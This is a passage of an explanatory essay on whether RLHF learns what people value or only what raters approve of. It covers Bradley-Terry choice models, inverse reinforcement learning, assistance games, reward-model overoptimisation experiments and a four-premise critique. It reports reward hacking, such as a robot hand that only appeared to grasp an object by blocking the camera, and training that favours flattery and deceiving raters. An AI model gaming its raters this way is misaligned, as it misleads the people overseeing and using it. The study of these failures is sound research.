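# Whether learning from human comparisons is value learning or only approval learning

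## How comparisons, demonstrations and assistance games convey what people want

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's choices between its outputs. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia have used it for their own language models. The people who choose, called raters, may be paid annotators or ordinary users. A rater's choice of the better of two outputs is called a comparison.

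Some researchers think comparisons are evidence of what people value, meaning what they want to be the case, so training on them is a kind of value learning. Others think comparisons show only approval, which is a rater's verdict on what is on the screen, given the time and knowledge the rater has. A system trained on approval may learn to flatter, or to make failed work look finished. Many of the critics come from research on two other methods. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's goals from what the person does. In assistance games, a person and a machine are partners who share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

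All three methods address the difficulty people have in writing down what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows an example from a well-known textbook, in which a vacuuming robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, forever. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to write a formula for a properly scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings.

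### From a pair of outputs to a trained policy

Later developers followed the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answered questions instead of merely continuing the text. For each of 33,000 prompts, the contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking contains a comparison for every pair of answers, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36.

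A comparison records which output the rater preferred. Turning many such records into a score takes a choice model, an assumption about how what people want bears on what they choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a number r, its reward, and sets the chance that a rater picks A over B at

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

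The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, the rater is predicted to pick A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the predicted rate is 73%. For a difference of 2, e^−2 is 0.135, and 1 divided by 1.135 gives about 88%. For a difference of 4, the rate is 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins.

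The predicted choice between two outputs depends only on the difference in their rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so a comparison doesn't show whether both outputs were good or both were bad. Lambert (2025, revised September 2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

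The rewards come from a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices probable under the formula. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the network scored the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scored the chosen answer 2 points below. In the second case, the next adjustment moves the two scores towards the rater's order.

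The formula allows for mistakes, but they become rarer as the difference in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues doubted that people behave like this. They supposed that raters make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer, so they added a 10% chance of a random pick. This caps the predicted chance of choosing the higher-reward option at 95%, and lowers it from 88% to 84% when the difference in reward is 2.

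The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That is not necessarily a sign of carelessness, since two people with identical rewards, each choosing independently by the formula, would agree about a pair 2 points apart only 79% of the time. But raters who wanted somewhat different things could produce the same agreement rate, and a single reward model treats disagreement as error whether it comes from noise or from different goals.

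In the last stage the language model becomes the policy, the thing that training shapes into a rule for what to say. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. No person looks at these answers as they go by, because the reward model stands in for the rater. Ouyang and colleagues had the policy maximise, on average,

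r(x, y) − β log [π(y given x) / π_start(y given x)],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy under training and π_start the model that had learned only from the contractors' written answers. The second term is a charge for moving away from the starting point. An answer that the policy has made ten times likelier than it was at the start costs 2.3β, and the developer sets β. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, and hence developers call the charge a KL penalty.

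The penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. The reward model's scores are based on comparisons of answers from earlier versions of the language model, and without the penalty the policy will find strange answers that score well without being good. Lambert treats this over-optimisation as inherent in the set-up, since the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut since 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the underlying optimisation problem is the same.

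Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values". They also noted that the contractors had not written most of the prompts, so the contractors had to guess from the text what a customer had meant, and could guess wrong.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

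Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, without anyone judging anything. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and the person's behaviour presumably serves it. The researcher or the machine observes what she does over time, such as which route she drives or the order of her steps in making coffee, and looks for a reward that would make sense of her behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting from a reward and looking for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

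Behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a person wants. A commuter who takes the slow road may like the view, or may never have heard of the motorway. Mathematically, a reward of zero everywhere makes every possible behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the person does. The researcher therefore has to assume something about the demonstrator. Early work assumed that she acts optimally, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call demonstration by an expert. Even then, many reward functions usually fit, and the researcher needs a further rule for choosing one. Later work relaxed the assumption to a noisy expert, who takes each course of action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value to her.

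With only two courses of action, the noisy-expert assumption is the Bradley-Terry formula. Demonstrations and comparisons therefore differ much more in what the person does than in the kind of assumption that connects her behavior with what she wants. Lambert describes the two problems as closely related, although RLHF researchers seldom cite the IRL literature. IRL also needs a human model, that is, assumptions about what people know and how they err, so the charge that comparisons capture only approval cannot rest on IRL not needing one.

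Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in IRL as a way to give machines goals. The first, which is simple to repair, is that the robot adopts the person's desires as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning will correctly infer a desire for coffee, but its goal should be for the person to get coffee, not to get coffee itself. The second is that IRL assumes the person acts as though nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it, so a good teacher stops to explain, shows where the spare beans are, and lets the pupil try and fail. Standard IRL doesn't allow for this behaviour, because it looks like an inefficient way of getting coffee.

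### Assistance games

Their remedy was to model both parties. An assistance game, which they called a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, has two players, a human and a robot. The game starts with a random draw of θ (theta), a parameter that fixes what the human wants. The human sees θ and the robot does not, but both know how likely each value was before the draw. At every step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see each other's action. Both then earn the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot therefore earns reward only by serving the human's goal, which it does not know at the start.

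A small example from the same paper shows what the shared reward changes. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, for some θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends. Suppose the human's θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to every θ.

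If she acts as though the robot did not exist, she makes two staples. A robot running IRL infers that θ is below one half, estimates it at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own turn is worth 0.02 less to her, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The best move for her own turn leads the robot to a worse choice, so a player who shares the robot's reward has good reason to teach it, even though neither teaching nor learning was written into the game as a goal.

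Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the paper, built a general programme for AI on this idea. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the three principles of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only aim is to bring about what people prefer, it is initially uncertain what that is, and its information about their preferences ultimately comes from human behaviour. Russell opposes the "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. A machine that treats its objective as certain has reason to resist correction, but if it is uncertain about the objective, it has reason to let a person switch it off, since the attempt is evidence about what the objective should be.

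Russell grants that uncertainty about the objective makes no practical difference if no further evidence about it can arrive, because the machine may as well average over the possible objectives and pursue the average as though it were certain. A policy being trained against a finished reward model is in roughly this position. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and no answer can provide new evidence about the rater until someone collects another round of comparisons.

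The three principles still allow learning from comparisons, since picking the better of two outputs is human behaviour like any other. Christiano and colleagues observed that their method can be seen as an instance of the cooperative framework in which the human can only state a preference. The camps disagree partly about how much a person can convey through comparisons, and partly about what the machine should assume about that person.

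### How comparisons came to prevail

In 2017 Russell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Dylan Hadfield-Menell were working on assistance games at Berkeley, and several of them had a background in robotics. Paul Christiano at OpenAI and Jan Leike at DeepMind were working on comparisons, and wanted a method that would work with large neural networks. They did not see themselves as opponents of the Berkeley group. Christiano and colleagues cite Russell among those who had warned about machines with the wrong objective, and offer comparisons as a step towards dealing with that problem.

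The researchers argued against relying on demonstrations because people can recognise a good result in many tasks that they could not perform, such as steering a simulated robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Contractors needed no expertise to compare two clips of one or two seconds, and each comparison took them three to five seconds. They could also answer that the clips were equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

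The 2017 system was in one respect closer to an assistance game than the language-model recipe that followed. It kept collecting human comparisons throughout training, and it selected pairs of clips on which several separately fitted reward models disagreed, a crude measure of uncertainty about the reward. Christiano and colleagues reported that selecting pairs this way made performance worse in some tasks.

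The same announcement includes an early example of what critics of RLHF worry about. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to the raters to be grasping it. The researchers fixed that particular case by adding visual cues that helped the raters judge depth.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned the method into a research programme. They split the problem into learning what to achieve, from a person's feedback, and learning how to achieve it, by reinforcement learning. They state two assumptions: that machines can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A judge only has to recognise success, while a demonstrator has to know which actions lead to it, and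 a machine that imitates her will seldom do much better than she can. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be no easier than giving it, though they think the advantage returns if the user also asks for an explanation. They add that nothing guarantees the programme will work. Much of the later dispute concerns the second assumption, because a rater who cannot tell success from its appearance has no such advantage.

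Comparisons became the main method in practice through their use in language models. Researchers began applying them to text in 2019, first to style and summaries and later to general instructions. By 2022 Leike co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, and Christiano, who had since left the company, co-wrote the paper. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods, with slight changes in how it collected the data.

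None of this refuted the alternatives. Lambert attributes the neglect of IRL mainly to the way engineers arrived at a stable form of RLHF. Assistance games had a computational disadvantage, since fitting a reward model doesn't require finding the best pair of strategies for the human and the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that this problem is much easier than it looks, because the robot need only track the state of the world and its own beliefs about θ, but they conceded that the simplified problem could still be very hard to solve.

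### What human comparisons still do

Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. Lambert divides the later training of a language model into imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for example by checking a sum or running tests on code. Effort has been shifting towards verifiable rewards. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. In contrast, most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, used problems with verifiable answers, and reward models fitted to preferences were added at the end to refine the model. Lambert associates preference training largely with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, but he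 rejects the idea that this makes it superficial.

AI systems also do much of the comparing. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a language model picks which of two answers better fits a principle from the list. The rest works as in ordinary RLHF. More recently, developers have had language models write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single prompt, and had another model grade answers against them. If the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the criteria might be that the answer lists exactly five, that each comes from a different culture, and that the language is engaging. AI comparisons are attractive because they are much cheaper. According to Lambert, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one by an AI model costs less than a cent.

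Written principles and rubrics change what the judge attends to, and flattery has no effect on a program that checks code by running it. But when an AI model compares two answers, the training signal still depends on how the answers look to a judge. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy with little bias, while those of AI models are consistent but more biased, with effects on the trained system that can be hard to foresee. For example, language models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models.

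People still provide some of the comparisons used to train models. Some researchers get their best results by sending the hard cases to human raters and the rest to a model, and Nvidia has combined purchased human comparisons with AI feedback in several recent models. Companies treat good human data as a serious commercial advantage. Users also supply some of this data when they choose between two chatbot replies or click a thumbs-up button, though some developers use those votes only to evaluate their models. Outside the companies that train the latest leading models, no one knows how much of the preference data comes from people.

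## The difference between approval and value, and the argument that turns on it

A rater's approval is her verdict on what she sees, and her values are what she wants to be the case. Between the two is her considered approval, the verdict she would give with more information, time or help. The formal models represent value as a true reward, such as the one that θ determines in an assistance game.

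The training data records only approval. Considered approval is hypothetical unless someone gives the rater the extra hour or the expert adviser, and researchers have to infer value from other evidence. On easy questions this hardly matters. A rater who wants to know the capital of Peru and has to choose between "Lima" and "Cusco" will probably pick the answer she would pick after looking it up, which is also the one she wanted.

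### Three raters

Suppose a rater compares two summaries of a long medical article. One reads well but contains an invented figure, and the other is accurate but dull. She has no time to open the article, so she picks the one that reads well. If she had read the article, she would have picked the other, because she wanted an accurate summary. Her approval was mistaken, but her considered approval agrees with her values. Raters made the same kind of mistake with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. OpenAI's researchers added visual cues, which brought the raters' approval closer to their considered approval.

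Now suppose the rater has written a business plan and asks what is wrong with it. One answer lists its flaws and the other calls it visionary. She knows the praise is flattery but picks it anyway because she enjoys reading it. She has not been deceived, so more information would not change her choice, but more time might, if by the next morning she would rather have had the criticism. Her approval can therefore differ from her values even when she has no false beliefs, and her considered approval depends on whether she gets more facts or more time. If she only wanted cheering up, however, she got what she wanted, and there is no gap between her approval and her values. The training data would contain the same comparison in either case. The wording of the question she is asked as a rater also matters, because she can honestly say that she likes the flattering answer more and that the critical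 one is the better assessment.

Finally, a man asks a chatbot to help him bet his savings at roulette, and chooses between two replies. He knows the odds, has thought about it for months, and wants to play. He approves of the reply with the more useful plan, would still approve of it on reflection, and it serves what he wants to be the case. All three notions therefore favor the same reply, but it conflicts with his interests, meaning what is good for him whether he wants it or not, because he may well be ruined.

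Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives several reasons why people prefer things that harm them. They may not know about the harm, they may be addicted, they may give far too much weight to the near future, or they may want to hurt themselves. Not all of these people are like the gambler. Someone who doesn't know about the harm is like the rater with the medical summary, and an addict who wishes he could stop is closer to the woman with the business plan. Approval, considered approval and value all favor the same thing only when a person wants something harmful with full knowledge of the harm.

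These cases need different remedies. Better-informed raters would help with the medical summary, and asking a better question or letting the rater sleep on it might help with the business plan. Learning more accurately what the gambler wants would not help him. IRL and assistance games also try to learn what people want, so harmful wants are a poor argument for replacing comparisons with either of them.

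### Whether preferences can stand for values

They are a better argument against aiming at preferences at all. Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, separates six things that an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Revealed preferences are those a person shows in her behaviour. Informed preferences are those she would have if she were rational and knew the facts, which is close to considered approval. A system aligned with values, in Gabriel's sense, does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it, which is a more demanding standard than what a person wants to be the case.

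Gabriel has two further objections to revealed preferences. First, people have preferences about how others live, including about others' sexuality, and some of these preferences are malicious. Second, preferences adapt to circumstances. He quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than luckier people would. A machine that served their preferences would give them little, because they had lowered their expectations.

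More information would correct some preferences, but not the harmful or malicious ones. Gabriel takes this point from David Hume, who held that someone could be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end at all. Some philosophers reply that ends can also be irrational, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel thinks this view is too contested to build on and looks instead for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

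Others have since taken up the complaint. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that developers who use RLHF have substituted preferences for values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call a preference a "thin" concept because it orders two options without giving the reason. Values such as honesty, humour or health are "thick" because applying them requires describing a thing as well as rating it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct their preferences out of such values, often on the spot, and that a machine needs to know the values to predict which choices a person would endorse in a new situation.

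For example, two raters may both prefer answer A to answer B, one because it is more honest and the other because it is shorter. They give the same comparison here, but they will disagree about the next pair, in which the more honest answer is the longer one.

A defender of comparisons can answer that a reward model learns from many thousands of pairs, and that in some of them the more honest answer is not the shorter one. Reward models also start out as language models trained on a great deal of text about honesty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words, though they doubt that such models can reason reliably with those words. So a reward model may learn more than the comparisons record, but the reasons behind the choices have to come from another source.

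Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' point about incomparable options is harder to answer. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If she were indifferent, a slight improvement to one option would make her prefer it, but she may remain as torn as before. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent her preferences because it gives every option a number, so one option must score higher or the two must be equal. Christiano and colleagues dropped the pairs that their contractors could not compare, so the reward model learned nothing from such cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single number is adequate where people readily trade one thing against another, as they do when they buy groceries, plan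 a trip or check maths homework.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that raters in RLHF are mostly not reporting their own preferences. The contractors who trained InstructGPT judged how well an answer followed the instructions, much as a teacher marks an essay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. They conclude that RLHF in practice teaches a system standards for its role, such as helpfulness, and that the comparisons are only data about those standards. This partly supports the critics, because a score for following instructions is no guide to what is good for a user over months or years. But it also means that critics should object when raters apply the standards badly, not when their ratings fail to reveal what they themselves value.

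Somebody still has to decide what standard the raters apply. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) criticise Anthropic researchers for letting raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves in 2022, because they expect this to produce inconsistent results and think it leaves unsettled what a system may acceptably do.

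Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to follow the user's intentions, including unstated ones such as not being misled, but they acknowledged that it learned the stated preferences of one particular group. In a preliminary test, contractors who had supplied no training data preferred the model's answers about as often as the 40 or so original contractors did, so the model had not merely learned the original contractors' quirks. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups and on questions where people disagree. The test is evidence that answers approved by one set of contractors will also be approved by another, but both sets may approve of the same mistakes.

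The objection that preferences are not values also applies to the rivals of RLHF. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include IRL and assistance games in the tradition they criticise, since both represent what a person wants as a reward to maximise. Russell answers by defining preferences very broadly. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he says that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, because in the long run people don't want to become dependent on machines. A preference in this sense is much closer to a value than to a choice between two options, so it is also harder to observe.

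### Two gaps between the score and what the rater wants

A policy maximises the reward model's score, which can fail the rater in two ways. The reward model may mispredict her approval and give a high score to an answer she would have rejected, which is called the prediction gap. It may also predict her approval correctly when she approves of an answer that doesn't match what she values, as happened with the medical summary. This second failure is called the judgement gap.

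With both gaps, the score goes up while the answers get worse, so they are easy to confuse. But more comparisons and a larger reward model narrow only the prediction gap, not the judgement gap. They may even make the judgement gap's effects worse, because a reward model that predicts raters perfectly also predicts their mistakes. Whether a trained policy has internal goals, and what they might be, is a separate question, and Russell told CNN in 2023 that nobody knows the answer for language models.

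### Overoptimisation without a human rater

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the prediction gap on its own. Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human rater with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, with the higher-scoring answer always winning. They set aside a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

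They optimised by reinforcement learning, with the KL penalty set to zero in most runs, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured how far optimisation had gone by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for 1,000 answers and about 10 for 60,000.

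As d grew, the proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. Two formulas fitted its course:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly it curves back down. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

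One prompt Gao and colleagues used was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. Gao and colleagues warn that results for single questions are erratic, and that the gold score rises and falls cleanly only when averaged over many questions. The gold model also rated the pothole answer above the sponge. Most people would call that a mistake, but in the experiment it counts as an improvement because there is nothing beyond the gold model to check it against.

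Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not overoptimise more, and both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance from their starting points. Like stopping early, the KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point without improving the gold score at any given distance, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

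*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that developers cannot always afford a bigger reward model, because reward models are usually built from language models that are already expensive to train. Doing without a reward model does not help either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that researchers have found the same rise and fall with methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

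Gao and colleagues connect their curves with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. In the mildest form of the law, the proxy score is the true score plus random noise. If the true scores follow a normal distribution and the noise is normal too, an answer whose proxy score is x above average has a true score that is, on average,

x × (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

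above average. If the two variances are equal, an answer 4 points up on the proxy is really 2 points up. Half of the apparent gain is an illusion, but pushing the proxy score higher still pushes the true score higher, so noise of this kind cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues put most of the fall down to answers unlike any that the proxy had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will infer that longer is better without limit, and the policy will write at ever greater length. They had seen this happen in other experiments.

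The experiment had no rater to fool or flatter, so it is no evidence that RLHF teaches approval instead of value. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this. They say overoptimisation can also come from a mismatch between the labels and what people intend, which their set-up leaves out. Their example is the grasping robot, where the labels were based on appearances.

They also estimated how much collecting fresh comparisons during training would help. If k rounds of comparisons each cover an equal part of the distance, and α and β stay constant, the final gold score rises by βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. With human raters, though, each round adds comparisons from people who make the same mistakes as before.

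### The critique in four premises

Russell told CNN that RLHF is "just a technical term for saying, 'Good dog!' and 'Bad dog!'" When a model produces something it shouldn't, a person gives it negative feedback, and training adjusts its connections in the hope that it won't do it again. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) make a more specific criticism in *AssistanceZero*, a paper on assistance games that Russell co-wrote: "Annotators can be fooled into giving positive feedback for unhelpful actions". They say this gives a system an incentive to deceive, and that training for highly rated single replies discourages it from asking what the user meant.

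The case against comparisons, as value learning, needs four premises:

1. Developers fit the reward model to raters' verdicts.
2. Those verdicts depart systematically from what raters want.
3. Optimisation steers the policy towards outputs where the departure is large.
4. Another way of learning what people want avoids the problem.

If the first three premises are true, training produces a rater-directed Goodhart effect, in which raters' verdicts become more favorable while what they were meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. The fourth premise turns this criticism of RLHF into a reason to use something else.

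Premise 1 comes close to describing the method, since the reward model is fitted only to the raters' choices. The dog comparison illustrates this but leaves out that raters usually judge against criteria, which a dog's owner seldom announces. A defender of the method can accept the premise and argue that a rater's verdict is evidence of value, as an exam mark is evidence of knowledge.

Premise 2 depends on the word "systematically". If raters err at random, the calculation about noise suggests that optimisation loses some of its benefit but does no harm. The critics' argument requires errors that lean one way, such as a regular preference for the confident answer over the correct one. The frequency of such errors must vary with the task, since almost anyone can check that a list has five items but hardly anyone can check a long program in a minute. The evidence includes proofs about raters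 who see only part of a system's behaviour, and studies of whether raters reward flattery. If raters' verdicts depart only from their considered approval, the natural response is to keep the method and give raters more help.

Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. A rater's bias can mislead the policy only if the reward model has learned it and the policy can produce outputs that exploit it. The reward model may never learn a bias that shows up rarely or irregularly. Gao and colleagues have the clearest curves of an optimiser exploiting errors, but those errors were the proxy's, not the raters'. It is reasonable to expect the same with raters' errors, because a policy responds to the score and has no access to its source, but this is still an inference.

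The same curves rise before they fall, so training on a flawed measure can still help if it stops soon enough. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on the TruthfulQA benchmark. On tasks where answers should use only information from the source text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was also trained on written demonstrations, so the improvement can't all be attributed to comparisons. But the results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the critique, which holds that a system trained on verdicts learns only to please.

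For premise 4, Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward, not on feedback about it. This is true by definition in the mathematical game. But a real assistant never observes the true reward and has to infer it from what people do, using a human model that Laidlaw and colleagues say must be accurate. If that model assumes that people always know what the assistant has done, the assistant will treat a deceived person's satisfaction as evidence that it did well, just as a reward model would.

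Behaviour can mislead an observer even when nobody intends to deceive. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Russell gives the example of someone taking money from a cash machine, who could be a customer, a thief with a secret code or an actor in a film. He also often warns about social media, telling CNN that the algorithms that choose what people see have learned to manipulate them into more predictable versions of themselves. Those algorithms learn largely from what users click on and watch, which is behaviour rather than a considered judgement between two options.

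Russell could reply that such an algorithm pursues clicks as a fixed objective, whereas the machine he proposes would treat a click as a clue to something else and remain unsure what that is. This difference is real, but it lies in how the machine uses its evidence, and a developer could treat comparisons as clues in the same way. Premise 4 therefore needs a further argument, either that behaviour is better evidence than verdicts or that uncertainty about the goal protects people even when the evidence is equally poor.

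## What comparisons reveal when raters see everything

Premise 2 of the critique is that raters' verdicts depart systematically from what raters want. But if raters see everything a system does and choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons contain all the information a developer needs to find the best policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved this theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), and Lang, Foote and colleagues restated it more simply in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Russell co-wrote both papers, so the result is unlikely to be special pleading for RLHF.

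### From choice rates to the best policy

The theorem concerns the return of a stretch of behaviour, which is its total reward. Suppose raters compare stretches A and B many times and pick A 73% of the time. Under the formula, A's return must then be about 1 higher than B's, because a larger difference in return always gives a higher predicted rate. In general, if raters pick A at rate p, the difference is log(p / (1 − p)).

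These differences add up. If raters also pick B over C 88% of the time, B is 2 above C. A must then be 3 above C, and raters will pick A over C about 95% of the time. A developer can link pairs in this way to place every possible stretch of behaviour on one scale, with the distances as well as the order. The comparisons don't set the scale's zero point, so they determine the return only up to an additive constant.

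The constant does not affect which policy is best. A policy can lead to different stretches of behaviour, and it is judged by the average of their returns, weighted by how likely each stretch is. Adding 10 to every return adds 10 to every policy's average, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Comparisons of whole stretches of behaviour don't determine how the reward is distributed within a stretch. A return of 4 could be a reward of 3 followed by 1, or 1 followed by 3. Skalse and colleagues show that raters could reveal this too by comparing fragments of behaviour, although some of the comparisons would be odd, such as a single step against no behaviour at all.

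Under the same idealised assumptions, demonstrations reveal less than comparisons. If a button gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, an expert behaves exactly as she would if it always gave 1, so her behaviour shows only the average reward. The average is enough to find the best policy in the same environment, but if the odds change, a system that learned from her may be badly wrong about the button's expected reward. A rater who compares finished stretches of behaviour sees which outcome occurred, so her choices distinguish the 0 from the 2.

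The theorem depends on raters making mistakes. Raters who never erred would pick A over B every time, whether A was slightly or vastly better, so the developer would learn only the order. The order isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the order doesn't show whether a policy should get B for certain or take an even chance of A or C. If the error rates show that A is 1 unit above B and B is 3 units above C, the developer knows that getting B for certain is better.

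### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee holds only if all of the following are true:

- Raters see everything in the behaviour that matters to them. Lang and colleagues go on to show that the guarantee can fail when they see only part of it.
- They choose by the return of what they have seen, ignoring what might happen next.
- Their mistakes follow the logistic formula exactly.
- They all want the same thing, and a total reward can represent it.
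- The comparisons are unlimited, and cover every stretch of behaviour the system could produce.

No real project meets the last condition. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model received every answer in full and its comparisons were always consistent, but the proxies fitted to its 90,000 comparisons still failed under heavy optimisation. The theorem therefore does not rule out the prediction gap in practice.

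The exact form of the mistakes matters because the developer uses error rates to infer how far apart two stretches are in value. Lang and colleagues say the formula is false of real people and regard it as an optimistic simplification. If raters pick at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they will choose the better of two stretches 4 points apart about 93% of the time. A developer who doesn't allow for the random picks will infer a difference of 2.6 points.

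A worse problem is that some faults are easier to notice than others. A rater who sees the whole text might reject a misspelt answer 99% of the time, but one with an overstated conclusion only 60% of the time. The formula would then deduct 4.6 points for the spelling mistake and 0.4 for the overstatement. If she cares more about the overstatement, the scores reverse her priorities. This would be a systematic departure of the kind premise 2 describes, and it can happen even when no information is hidden from the rater, if the faults she notices most easily aren't the ones she cares about most.

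### Means that the reward model treats as ends

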